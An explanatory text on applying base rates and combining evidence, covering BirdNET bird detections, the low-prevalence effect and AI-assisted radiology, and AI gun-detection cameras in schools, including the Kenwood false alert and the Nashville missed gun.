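Surveyors often need to know only whether a species was at a site, not whether each detection is correct. In the BirdForum thread *How should I interpret BirdNET results*, a user lists the highest score and the number of detections for each species. The Eurasian curlew has 18 detections with a highest score of 0.853, and the long-eared owl has a single detection with a score of 0.845. The highest scores are almost the same, but the curlew seems more believable because BirdNET reported it repeatedly.

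Repeated detections can be strong evidence if they are independent. Suppose an owl visits a site on one night in 100, and a detection is 20 times as likely on a night when the owl is there as on a night when it isn't. One detection raises the odds that the owl was present from 1/99 to 20/99, a 17% chance. A second, independent detection that night multiplies the odds by 20 again, raising the chance to 80%, and a third raises it to 99%.

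But the sound could have been a squeaking gate. If BirdNET mistakes a gate for an owl once, it will probably do so again whenever the gate squeaks, just as it would probably detect a real owl again whenever the owl hoots. Nine more detections of the same sound are about equally probable under both explanations, so their combined likelihood ratio is close to 1. After ten detections, the chance of an owl is still about 17%.

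BirdNET can count the same sound more than once. It can overlap its three-second segments, and the BOU summary recommends an overlap of about two seconds because it improves performance. A new segment then starts about every second, so one short call can appear in three segments and produce three detections.

Singer and colleagues' results show how much repeated detections can help. Among the checked grey-headed woodpecker detections with scores above 0.82, 64% were correct. When the same site also had at least one woodpecker detection scored 0.99 or higher within 12 hours before or after, 95% were correct. A woodpecker in its territory calls often, whereas chance errors are scattered across the survey. The survey's 5,760 hours contain about 6.9 million segments. If the classifier misidentified one segment in 100,000 as a bird that was never there, it would produce about 69 false detections,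 or only about one per site.

The rule works less well when the source of error is always present, as wind was on the Hawaiian mountains. The petrels there nest on windy slopes, and Navine and colleagues believe that their classifier had learned to associate wind with petrels. On Mauna Kea, 97.5% of all segments scored in the top eighth for the whole study, although petrels called in only 19% of them. Someone counting high scores would have recorded petrels in almost every segment, but most of those detections would have been wind.

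A reviewer should therefore look for detections that are unlikely to share a cause of error. Detections on different days and in different weather are better evidence than several within a minute, and different types of call are better evidence than one repeated note. Listening to one clip from each cluster will often reveal that a gate or the wind made the sound.

### Leaving unlikely species off the list

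BirdNET can also remove unlikely species before it shows any scores. It uses sightings from eBird, a public database of bird records, to estimate how likely each species is to occur at a given place in a given week. Like iNaturalist's default filter, it then leaves out every species below a cut-off, which the user can change.

Restricting BirdNET to a regional species list helps most when a survey tracks the ordinary birds of a well-recorded region. BirdNET can report thousands of species that could not be there, and each is another possible wrong answer. Symes and colleagues recommend regional lists because they keep the program from reporting a similar-sounding bird from far away. In Taiwan, however, the cut-off left the woodcock on Sethi and colleagues' list, and all 50 woodcock detections they checked were false.

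As on iNaturalist, the cut-off can hide new arrivals. It can also hide nocturnal and secretive birds, because a list based on observers' sightings may leave them out. Funosas and colleagues note that recorders with BirdNET often find more species in Europe than observers do, because the recorders pick up these birds.

Singer and colleagues switched off the eBird filter to avoid excluding species too early, then limited their analysis to 110 species known to breed in the region. That suited a study of breeding birds, but the list would have excluded any species that had just started breeding there. A survey looking for such species could add them to the list and have an expert listen to their highest-scoring detections, while keeping the cut-off for all other species.

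## Medical images: rare disease, human readers and AI opinions

An expert who checks a classifier's output can also miss rare categories. People who search images for a target miss a larger share of targets when they are rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, prevalence being the medical term for a base rate. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that making targets rarer has, alone, raised miss rates in experiments from 10% to 30–40% or more. The effect could be serious in breast cancer screening, where cancer might be present in only 0.5% of images, according to Wolfe (2022), in *How one block of trials influences the next*.

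### Why people miss rare targets

A reader, as medicine calls someone who interprets images, might miss more tumours because they see them less clearly or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Signal detection theory, which earlier described the taxi witness's cut-off, measures these two things separately:

discrimination = z(sensitivity) − z(false positive rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(sensitivity) + z(false positive rate)]

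Here z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 16% becomes −1. A reader who reports a tumour in 84% of the images that contain one and in 16% of healthy images has a discrimination of 2 and a criterion of 0. A second reader, whose rates are 58% and 4%, has the same discrimination but a criterion of 0.8, because they demand more evidence before reporting a tumour.

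Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons, from 29 publications, between searches in which targets were rare (1–30% of trials) and searches in which about half the trials had one. Searchers' criterion for reporting a target was on average 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, while discrimination did not reliably change. The shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each extra percentage point of difference in target frequency. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

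The true shift may be smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which suggests that some studies with weak results were never published. Also, fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Few studies used base rates below 1%, so the size of the shift at the base rates of cancer screening is uncertain.

### How feedback changes the standard

The shift was about one standard deviation larger when participants were told after each trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that "no" was correct, so people learn to expect "no".

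*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested this with medical images. The researchers analysed the answers of 25 novices and 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, who judged whether photographs of white blood cells showed blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. Each person judged 360 images with feedback after every answer and 360 without. Blast cells appeared in half of the first 120 images of each set and in 20% of the rest. The researchers did not tell participants how common blast cells were.

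With feedback, both groups became stricter when blast cells became rare, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group shifted reliably. Among people who began without feedback, the novices' average criterion went from 0.04 to −0.09 and the professionals' from 0.37 to 0.31. The professionals were strict from the start, perhaps because they were used to seeing few blast cells at work.

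A strict standard can also persist after it stops being appropriate. Novices who had feedback first kept an average criterion of 0.89 in the next set, although half of its first 120 images showed blast cells. At that criterion, a novice of typical ability would report about 30% of blast cells, compared with about 63% at 0.04, where the other novices began. Wolfe found similar persistence when 803 people judged whether photographs of skin showed melanomas or harmless moles. A set with feedback made people stricter on the next set if melanomas had been rare, and more lenient if they had been common. The delay between sets, which could be minutes or days, had no significant effect. Sets without feedback had no clear effect on the next one.

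These results suggest a way to retrain readers. Caruso and colleagues describe earlier studies that inserted short bursts of common targets, with feedback, into long searches for rare ones. Searchers became more willing to report a target and remained so when targets became rare again.

Without feedback, people can shift in the opposite direction. In 2018, Levari and colleagues showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each was blue. As blue dots became rarer, people called more of the ambiguous dots blue. One explanation is that people who keep answering "no" without feedback cannot tell whether targets are rare or their standard is too strict, so they may relax it to be safe.

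This opposite shift is weaker in medical images, and was too small to be statistically significant in both the blood-cell and the skin studies. It is therefore safer to conclude that readers without feedback barely shift at all. Clinicians seldom get immediate feedback, which could make the low-prevalence effect smaller in hospitals than in laboratories. But they often know that a disease is rare, and Lyu and colleagues cite studies in which that knowledge alone made readers stricter.

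### When a stricter standard is justified

Demanding more evidence for a rare disease is not in itself a mistake, because Bayes's rule requires it. Reporting an image is worthwhile when the odds of disease after seeing it exceed the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The evidence must therefore satisfy

likelihood ratio > odds against disease × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

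If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the reader should report any image with more than about a 1% chance of showing disease, however common the disease is. The evidence needed to reach that 1% depends on the base rate. In a clinic where half the patients have the disease, a likelihood ratio above 0.01 is enough. In screening with a base rate of 0.5%, the ratio must be above about 2, which is 199 times as high.

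The table shows what a reader with a discrimination of 2 would find in 10,000 screening images, 50 of which show cancer.

| Reader's standard | Criterion | Cancers found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 42 | about 1,580 |
| Least harm, if a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms | 0.34 | 37 | about 890 |
| Fewest errors | 2.65 | 2 or 3 | 1 |

The reader in the last row makes about 49 errors, barely fewer than the 50 they would make by never reporting cancer. A stricter standard becomes a mistake when the reader treats all errors as equally bad. Feedback limited to "right" or "wrong" may encourage readers to weigh errors this way.

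Keeping the same standard of evidence after the base rate changes is also a mistake. A reader who moves from screening to a clinic for patients with suspicious scans, where cancer is more common, will miss too many cancers if they still demand as much evidence as before.

A reader may also miss rare targets because they take in less evidence, and changing their standard can't fully fix that. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory that people stop searching sooner when targets are rare. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, offer another explanation. They asked 60 people to look for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of trials, and often interrupted to ask whether their minds had wandered. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. But participants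 received no feedback. The effect is larger when people do receive feedback, and mind wandering may explain less of it then.

### Radiologists with AI predictions

An AI does not get bored, so it might help readers catch what they would otherwise miss. Caruso and colleagues say that AI cues and computer-aided detection can influence the low-prevalence effect, but they did not include either in their analysis. The largest experiment described here with professional readers and an AI varied the information the readers received, not how common disease was.

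In that experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists from companies that provide remote readings and asked them to estimate the probability that patients had various chest conditions. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained on about 250,000 X-rays and used only the image.

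Some radiologists saw different patients in each of the four experimental conditions. Others saw the same patients in all four, at least two weeks apart, which let the researchers compare a radiologist's estimates for one patient with and without the AI. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared all the estimates with the combined assessments of five experienced chest radiologists.

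The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing them did not make the radiologists more accurate on average. The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's, which improved their accuracy when the AI was confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Their accuracy also improved when they themselves were unsure and fell when they were confident.

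Clinical history made the radiologists more accurate. This may be partly because it changes the patient's base rate. A fever and a cough, for example, make pneumonia more likely before anyone looks at the X-ray. The AI's predictions did not use this information, so a radiologist who correctly combined the history with the AI's predictions should have done better than with either alone.

Extra information cannot, on average, harm someone who uses it perfectly, so the radiologists must have made mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much each AI prediction should have changed a radiologist's opinion, and found two mistakes. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, and they treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The researchers prove that the first mistake alone would only reduce the AI's benefit, but the second can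 make using the AI harmful.

They then calculated who should diagnose each patient, based on accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. In most cases, the best choice was either the radiologist alone or the AI alone. If the radiologists had correctly combined their own readings with the AI's, a radiologist with the AI would have been the best choice for many more patients.

### How to combine two opinions

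Suppose a disease has a base rate of 1%. A human reader estimates a 10% chance that a patient has it, and an AI estimates 20%. If the two opinions come from independent evidence, the combined probability is about 73%, rather than the 15% that averaging would give.

Both opinions already include the base rate, so, as when combining photographs with locations, one of the two counts must be divided out:

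combined odds = reader's odds × AI's odds / base-rate odds

The reader's odds are 1/9, the AI's are 1/4 and the base-rate odds are 1/99. The combined odds are 1/9 × 1/4 × 99 = 2.75, a probability of 73%. Both opinions are below 50% but much higher than the 1% base rate. The reader's evidence has a likelihood ratio of 11, and the AI's about 25.

The table gives the result for other AI scores when the reader's opinion is 10%.

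| AI's score | Average of the two | Combined, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 73% |
| 5% | 7.5% | 37% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 5.1% | 2.2% |

A score of 5% should make the reader more suspicious, even though it looks like disagreement, because it is five times the base rate of 1%. A score of 1% should not change the reader's mind. This is true only if the AI's scores are calibrated for the patients the reader sees. Otherwise, someone must first correct them for the training frequencies, as with the dengue screener.

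The result also depends on the evidence being independent. When one opinion reflects all the evidence behind the other, the combined probability is that of the better-informed opinion. Suppose the reader reached 10% because of a faint shadow, and the AI's score reflects only the same shadow. The AI's score then adds nothing, and the answer remains 10%, assuming the reader interpreted the shadow correctly. If the AI's score instead reflects everything the reader noticed and more, the answer is 20%.

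### Overlap, neglect and trust

Two people or programs looking at the same image usually share some evidence but not all. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, model these intermediate cases. In their model, a worker and an AI each have some of the clues to a yes-or-no question. Four quantities determine how well they do together:

- **Capability** is how much information each one's clues contain, and determines how accurate each would be alone.
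- **Overlap** is the share of the AI's clues that the worker already has.
- **Awareness** is how much of that overlap the worker takes into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).
- **Trust** is the weight the worker gives the AI's evidence, as a fraction of the weight it deserves given the overlap the worker perceives.

The worker adds up the evidence in log-odds:

log-odds after = base-rate log-odds + (worker's weight × worker's evidence) + (AI's weight × AI's evidence)

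If the reader and the AI are equally capable, the correct weight for each is 1 / (1 + overlap). Applying this weight to the reader's 10% and the AI's 20% gives the following probabilities.

| Overlap | Correct chance of disease |
|---|---|
| 0 | 73% |
| 25% | 47% |
| 50% | 30% |
| 75% | 20% |

A reader who ignores the overlap would estimate 73% in every row. This mistake of treating related evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and it could lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

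Kong and colleagues work out when an AI helps a worker who is unaware that its information overlaps with their own. If the AI is weak and mostly repeats what the worker knows, the worker does better alone than with the AI (impairment). If the AI is strong enough, it does better alone than the worker does with it (automation). In between, the worker with the AI does best (complementarity). The table gives the boundaries between these regions when half the answers are "yes", with the AI's capability as a multiple of the worker's.

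| Trust | Overlap | AI's help does harm below | AI alone is best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | never | 1.62 |
| 1 | 90% | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| 0.285 | 50% | never | 1.27 |
| 0.285 | 90% | 0.30 | 1.04 |

When 90% of their evidence overlaps, the worker and the AI do best together only within a narrow range of AI capability. Low trust protects the worker from a weak AI that repeats what they already know, because they give the repeated evidence less weight. But it also leads them to underuse a strong AI, so the AI alone starts to outperform the pair at a lower capability. Raising trust therefore doesn't always improve results.

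In this balanced case, by the model's formulas, a fully trusting worker who ignores overlap loses at most about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy compared with working alone. Double-counting makes the worker overconfident, but overconfidence alone does not change which answer they choose when both are equally likely beforehand. It can when the disease is rare, because the evidence must outweigh a low base rate. Kong and colleagues prove that any combination of AI and worker in the impairment or automation region at a 50% base rate stays in that region at every other base rate. Both regions grow as the base rate moves away from 50%, leaving fewer situations in which the worker and the AI do best together.

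They then estimated trust from an existing experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered alone, consulted either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. The analysis covered 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 people. People's accuracy rose from 61% to 82% after they consulted an AI. Those with GPT-4o were right 85% of the time, compared with 88% for GPT-4o alone. Those with Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

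The estimated trust was 0.285, so people gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of its proper weight. Some of this gap may reflect missing information rather than distrust. The researchers measured the strength of the AI's evidence by running it up to 50 times on each question and counting how often it was right. Participants saw only a conversation, so they could judge the AI's reasoning but could not know how reliable it was on that question. A simulated rule that chose between the two answers using only the person's confidence and the AI's accuracy on the question scored 2.6 points higher than the real participants with GPT-4o, but 1.4 points lower with Llama.

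The experiment provides less evidence about correlation neglect. The data ruled out a complete lack of awareness, but estimates of awareness were 0.3 by one method and 1 by another. Overlap was also low, at about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama.

None of these numbers comes from medicine, and Kong and colleagues warn that they may not apply there. Two readings of one X-ray could overlap far more than two answers to a physics question. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, which supports the direction of the result but not the figure of a quarter. Still, the model suggests that training medical AI to find what readers tend to miss could make it more useful without making it more accurate.

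### Why calibrated scores may not be enough

A reader can also make poor decisions with perfectly calibrated scores. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that this can happen even to a rational reader, which they define as one who never becomes less willing to act when the AI's score or the reader's own confidence rises.

In an invented example, an AI gives 100 patients a score of 20% and another 100 a score of 40%. The scores are calibrated, because 20 patients in the first group and 40 in the second have the disease. A human reader has also judged whether each patient's images look suspicious.

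| | AI's score is 20% | AI's score is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reader is suspicious | 14 of 20 are ill (70%) | 36 of 60 are ill (60%) |
| Reader is not suspicious | 6 of 80 are ill (8%) | 4 of 40 are ill (10%) |
| All patients | 20 of 100 are ill | 40 of 100 are ill |

Among patients the reader finds suspicious, a higher AI score means a lower chance of disease. This could happen because the reader and the AI use some of the same evidence. When the AI's score is high, the reader may be suspicious because of the same shadow on the image, but when the score is low, the reader may be suspicious because of the patient's history, which the AI was not given.

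Suppose an operation is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 65%. The best policy is to operate on the suspicious patients with a score of 20% but not on those with a score of 40%. A reader who takes higher scores more seriously will never adopt this policy.

The proposed solution is to calibrate the AI's scores separately for each level of the reader's confidence. In the example, a suspicious reader would see 70% instead of 20%, and 60% instead of 40%. A higher score would then always mean a higher chance of disease. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this human-aligned calibration. The reader must record an opinion before seeing the AI's score, and there must be enough past cases at each level of confidence to calibrate the scores.

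The evidence that alignment helps is still limited. The 2023 paper reanalysed data from people who had an AI's help to date paintings, detect sarcasm, recognise cities and guess incomes. People with the AI outperformed the AI alone only in the city task, where the AI's scores were best aligned with people's confidence, but the tasks differed in many other ways.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, ran a more direct test with 703 participants. Each participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw an AI's calibrated probability and could change their guess. The researchers varied the alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. When participants' first guess was not the best one, those with a better-aligned AI switched to the best guess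 at least 15 percentage points more often.

However, biasing the cards also changed the participants' own evidence. In a cleaner comparison, the researchers kept the cards the same and recalibrated the AI's scores for each level of participants' confidence, which improved the final guesses by only about two points. The recalibration removed only part of the misalignment, so a more thorough version might do better. Alignment may also help people learn how to use an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), which combines theory with data from two experiments, shows that a learner who assumes perfect alignment can find good decision rules with fewer serious mistakes, even when the alignment is only approximate.

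A score must also distinguish the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) gives a formula for how well a person would do if they switched to the AI's answer whenever it was more likely to be right than their own. Suppose the person is right 70% of the time. They would reach about 80% with an AI that is right 80% of the time but gives its correct and wrong answers similar scores, but could reach about 84% with one that is right only 75% of the time but usually scores its correct answers higher. In an experiment where 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common, more informative scores led to better decisions.

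All these methods depend on the reader's independent opinion, which becomes harder to obtain as the reader gets used to the AI. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, found that people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the AI's confidence, and that this could persist after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct reduced the effect. But feedback after every case also makes readers less willing to report rare targets, so a hospital that used it to keep readers' opinions independent might cause them to miss more cases of rare disease.

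## School cameras that look for guns

Someone at a school who receives a picture of a possible gun may have only a minute or two to decide whether to call the police, while a radiologist can usually take time over a doubtful image. On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew their guns on four teenagers outside Kenwood High School after software flagged an object in one boy's hand as a possible firearm. The object was a bag of Doritos, and officials had already cancelled the alert.

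The software, Gun Detect from the Virginia company Omnilert, searches video from a school's existing cameras for objects that look like guns. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that Omnilert's monitoring staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to the school district. The district's safety staff then look at the pictures and either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes", according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The district introduced the system in 2023 and had connected it to more than 7,000 cameras by spring 2024.

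### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

The district published this timeline eight days after the incident.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local police precinct because it is after school hours |
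| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated why the principal reported an alert that officials had cancelled 11 minutes earlier. According to the findings, quoted in the Baltimore Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators found that zooming in on a phone could make a user overlook the cancellation message. The principal noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact safety staff and speaking to the police, who said they had cleared the school grounds. The district said it had trained principals before switching the system on, but it had no attendance logs, so the investigators could not confirm this.

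The four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. According to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), the complaint describes at least six police cars and eight officers, several with guns drawn, who made the boys kneel, then handcuffed and searched all four. When the officers found no weapon, one said, "It's the Omnilert." No court has yet tested these allegations.

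*Omnilert*, a summary by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, also alleges that Omnilert's monitoring staff missed the error and that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. According to the complaint, quoted in Griffith's (2026) *Students sue Baltimore County schools*, officials used the technology with "no standards or protocols" to protect students against false alerts. Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review. The district defends its handling of the original alert but acknowledges problems with what happened after the cancellation.

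Accounts differ on why the software raised the alert. A company spokesperson blamed the way the bag was lit and other problems with the image. The inspector general said that the software based the alert on the position and angle of the student's hand as he held something near his hip, not on the bag alone.

The inspector general also found no racial bias, reasoning that the software analyses objects and does not consider race or gender. The boy's grandfather still believes that race played a part. All four students are Black, and he questions whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Software that does not consider race can still make more mistakes with one group than another, for example if it distinguishes objects less well against dark skin in poor light. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would test for this, but it would not show whether the principal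 would have treated white students differently.

### What the 96% and the 1% measure

Matthews reports that, according to the inspector general's investigation, Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. The investigation also found that fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. The lawsuit cites the investigation to support its claim that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives.

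That does not follow from the second figure. Some of the forwarded alerts showed replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Software that flags a replica has found an object that looks like a gun, as it was designed to do, even if nobody needs to call the police. An alert that did require a call may also have turned out to be harmless.

If 99% of the forwarded alerts were wrong, their precision would be 1%. The software's false positive rate, which is the share of harmless objects it flags, could still be tiny because guns are so rare at schools. The Baltimore Banner reports that the district received thousands of alerts. Suppose there were 5,000 in two years, from 7,000 cameras. If these were the 4% that remained after filtering, the software would have flagged about 125,000 objects. Each camera would then have produced a flag about every six weeks and a forwarded alert about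 every three years, despite filming people with phones, bottles and bags every school day.

Neither percentage shows how many guns the system missed, because a detector that recognised every gun and one that recognised half of them could both have produced these figures. Most alerts can be correct even when the target is rare. Some police face recognition systems, for example, are usually right when they report a match.

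### From a score of 90% to one chance in 11,000

According to the lawsuit, the software gave a 90% probability that the Kenwood image showed a firearm. Omnilert has not disclosed how it produces this score, so the following calculation is only an illustration.

Suppose the score is calibrated for a test in which half the images showed guns, so that a score of 90% has a likelihood ratio of 9, as in the webcap example. Now suppose that one in 100,000 objects the cameras track is a gun. The odds after the score are

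1/99,999 × 9 = 1/11,111

The chance that the object is a gun is therefore about 1 in 11,000.

If the score were instead calibrated for the district's cameras, nine in ten objects with a score of 90% would be guns. It would then be unlikely for so few alerts to require the police, unless scores of 90% were very rare or many of the guns were replicas.

People also examined the Kenwood image, and their decisions are further evidence. Suppose Omnilert's staff forward every alert about a real gun and 4% of the others. Forwarding an alert then multiplies the odds of a gun by 25. Suppose also that the district's reviewers cancel 5% of the alerts about real guns and 99% of the others. A cancellation then divides the odds by about 20.

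| Evidence so far | Chance of a gun |
|---|---|
| A camera tracks an object | 1 in 100,000 |
| The software gives it a score of 90% | 1 in 11,000 |
| Omnilert's staff forward the alert | 1 in 450 |
| The district's reviewers cancel it | 1 in 8,800 |

The figure of 1 in 450 is probably too high, because the monitoring staff look at the same picture as the software. An object that resembles a gun closely enough to get a high score is also more likely than most to mislead a person. Still, on the table's assumptions, missing the cancellation made the alert seem to the principal about 20 times as likely to be real as it was.

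### Matching the response to the probability

Whether a chance of 1 in 450 is high enough to act on depends on the action. Let p be the probability of a gun. Acting when there is no gun has a cost F, and failing to act when there is one has a cost M. The average cost of acting is (1 − p) × F, and the average cost of not acting is p × M. Acting is therefore better when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the decision threshold:

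p > F / (F + M)

The threshold is the harm from a false action divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from a miss. This is the same rule used for reporting a medical image, written as a probability instead of odds.

A district has several possible responses, each with its own threshold. The table measures losses in minutes of a reviewer's time. Missing a real gun counts as a loss of a million minutes, averaged over cases in which someone fires the gun and cases in which nobody does. All the loss figures are invented.

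| Response | Cost if there is no gun | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the picture and video again | 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Ask staff at the school to check from a safe distance | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Send police with guns drawn | 50,000 | 1 in 21 |

At 1 in 450, the alert justifies the first two responses but not the third. After the cancellation, at 1 in 8,800, it justifies only another look.

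By the formula, sending armed police at 1 in 450 is worthwhile only if a miss is about 450 times as harmful as a false armed response. Many people would say that a school shooting is so terrible that police should respond to any alert, and some parents may think the harm is that much greater. But the harm of a false response includes the risk that an officer shoots a child. According to the complaint, one officer thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem." False responses would also be frequent. If the district had 5,000 alerts in two years and sent armed officers to all of them, officers would respond about seven times a day.

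Some school alarms already offer different levels of response. WLRN's *Florida's mobile panic button system used 54,000 times* (2026) describes a button that school staff wear. Three presses summon help from within the school, such as a guard or a nurse, and eight alert police and medical dispatchers. Staff rarely used the button for safety threats. If every alert had summoned the police, most of the calls would have been unnecessary, and staff might have hesitated to ask for help with smaller problems.

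### Calling off a response

The case for calling the police immediately is that an armed student could start shooting during a review. At Kenwood, the review took about two minutes, and the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal's report. A district could therefore notify the police at once and call them off if reviewers saw no gun, which would avoid most of the delay. But this works only if the cancellation reaches the officers before they confront anyone. The inspector general warned that the district loses control of alert notifications once the police are involved, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

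Sending alerts to more people increases the chance that someone will miss a cancellation and act on a false alert. Five people from the school system and ten from the police department received the Kenwood alert. Suppose each recipient misses the cancellation and acts on one in 10,000 false alerts. Over 5,000 false alerts, 15 recipients would cause seven or eight mistaken responses, while three recipients would cause one or two. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts. The inspector general also recommended that staff view alerts in Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same format.

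Sending alerts to too few people would also be dangerous, because a real alert could go unread. A district can reduce both risks by letting several trained people validate alerts, and telling everyone else only after one of them has done so.

Police also need to know how uncertain an alert is. The first officer at Kenwood was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which sounds as if someone had seen a gun. The officer would have had much less reason to draw a weapon if he or she had known that software had flagged an object and three officials had found no threat. The Lawyers' Committee recommends that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers, and tell the officers when a call began with an AI alert. It also recommends that the dispatch system log cancellations automatically, and that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation.

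### What the picture adds

A reviewer who sees only "gun, 90%" has little to weigh against the base rate and can't tell a real alert from a false one with the same score. A picture lets the reviewer judge the evidence directly and use the base rate to decide what to look for. Students waiting for a ride after football practice are far more likely to be holding phones, drinks or snacks than guns, so the reviewer should check whether the object could be one of these. This check would have suggested the correct answer at Kenwood, where the complaint says the coach had given each boy a bag of Doritos.

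However, people who saw the picture reached different conclusions. Omnilert's staff forwarded the alert, the district's reviewers cancelled it, and the principal watched the video and still reported the alert. When police showed the picture to the boy who had held the bag, he said it didn't look like a gun.

The principal may have made the mistake more likely by enlarging the image, because enlarging a video frame adds no detail and cuts out surroundings that could explain what the person is holding. Evidence from another source is more useful than a longer look at the same frame. The next few seconds of video may show the student eating from the bag, a second camera may show the object from another side, and a coach still at the school can say what the students are holding.

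### When almost every alert needs no action

If fewer than 1% of alerts require the police, a reviewer who cancels all of them without looking will be right more than 99% of the time, but will also cancel the alert about a real gun. Reviewers are encouraged in this habit because almost every alert they open is a false alarm. Like readers of medical images, they may start to demand too much evidence or stop looking carefully.

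The 2022 massacre at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 21 people, shows how serious the effects of frequent alerts could be. The school's alert system often notified staff about police activity nearby, including pursuits of vehicles carrying undocumented migrants. A committee investigating the massacre found that frequent lockdowns may have "contributed to a diminished sense of vigilance" about alerts (Education Week, 2022). Bruggeman (2022), in *Uvalde school's alert system hampered by poor Wi-Fi and desensitized staff*, describes the same finding but also blames the school's poor Wi-Fi for making the alerts less effective.

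We can't tell from one incident with several causes how much the frequent alerts mattered. Many of the earlier alerts were accurate, since there were police chases near the school. But like people who receive mostly false gun alerts, the staff were almost never in danger when an alert came. Uvalde's schools now also use Omnilert.

Because Omnilert's monitoring staff filter the flags first, district reviewers would see about seven alerts a day instead of about 170, on the earlier assumptions. Seeing fewer alerts makes them less likely to dismiss one by habit, but the monitoring staff still see every flag. If 4% of flags reach the district and fewer than 1% of those require the police, the monitoring staff see more than 2,500 flags for each one that requires the police. They are the people most likely to dismiss flags by habit, and if they dismiss one that shows a gun, the district cannot review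 it.

Short bursts of common targets helped searchers in the laboratory, which suggests a partial remedy. A company or district could mix staged pictures of guns into the reviewers' work and tell them afterwards which ones they missed. This would also measure the reviewers' sensitivity, which real alerts cannot do because real guns are so rare. But the staged pictures would have to stay within a training system, because a principal who received one might call the police.

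### Guns that the cameras miss

Better review of alerts cannot help when the software raises none. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed a 16-year-old student in the cafeteria, injured another and then killed himself. The school had Omnilert, but the system did not detect his handgun before he fired.

Landymore's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that a student grazed by a bullet has sued Omnilert and System Integrations, the company that installed and maintained the system. The lawsuit, filed in May 2026, alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility limit what its software can detect. No court has ruled on these allegations.

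Omnilert's chief executive, David Fraser, said the system missed the gun because of where the shooter was in relation to the cameras, according to GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville*. Adrienne Battle, the city's schools director, said no system would catch everything a person might be carrying. Both explanations may be true, but neither addresses the allegation about disclosure. A district can accept that a detector will miss some guns and still need to know which ones, to decide where to put cameras and whether it also needs metal detectors.

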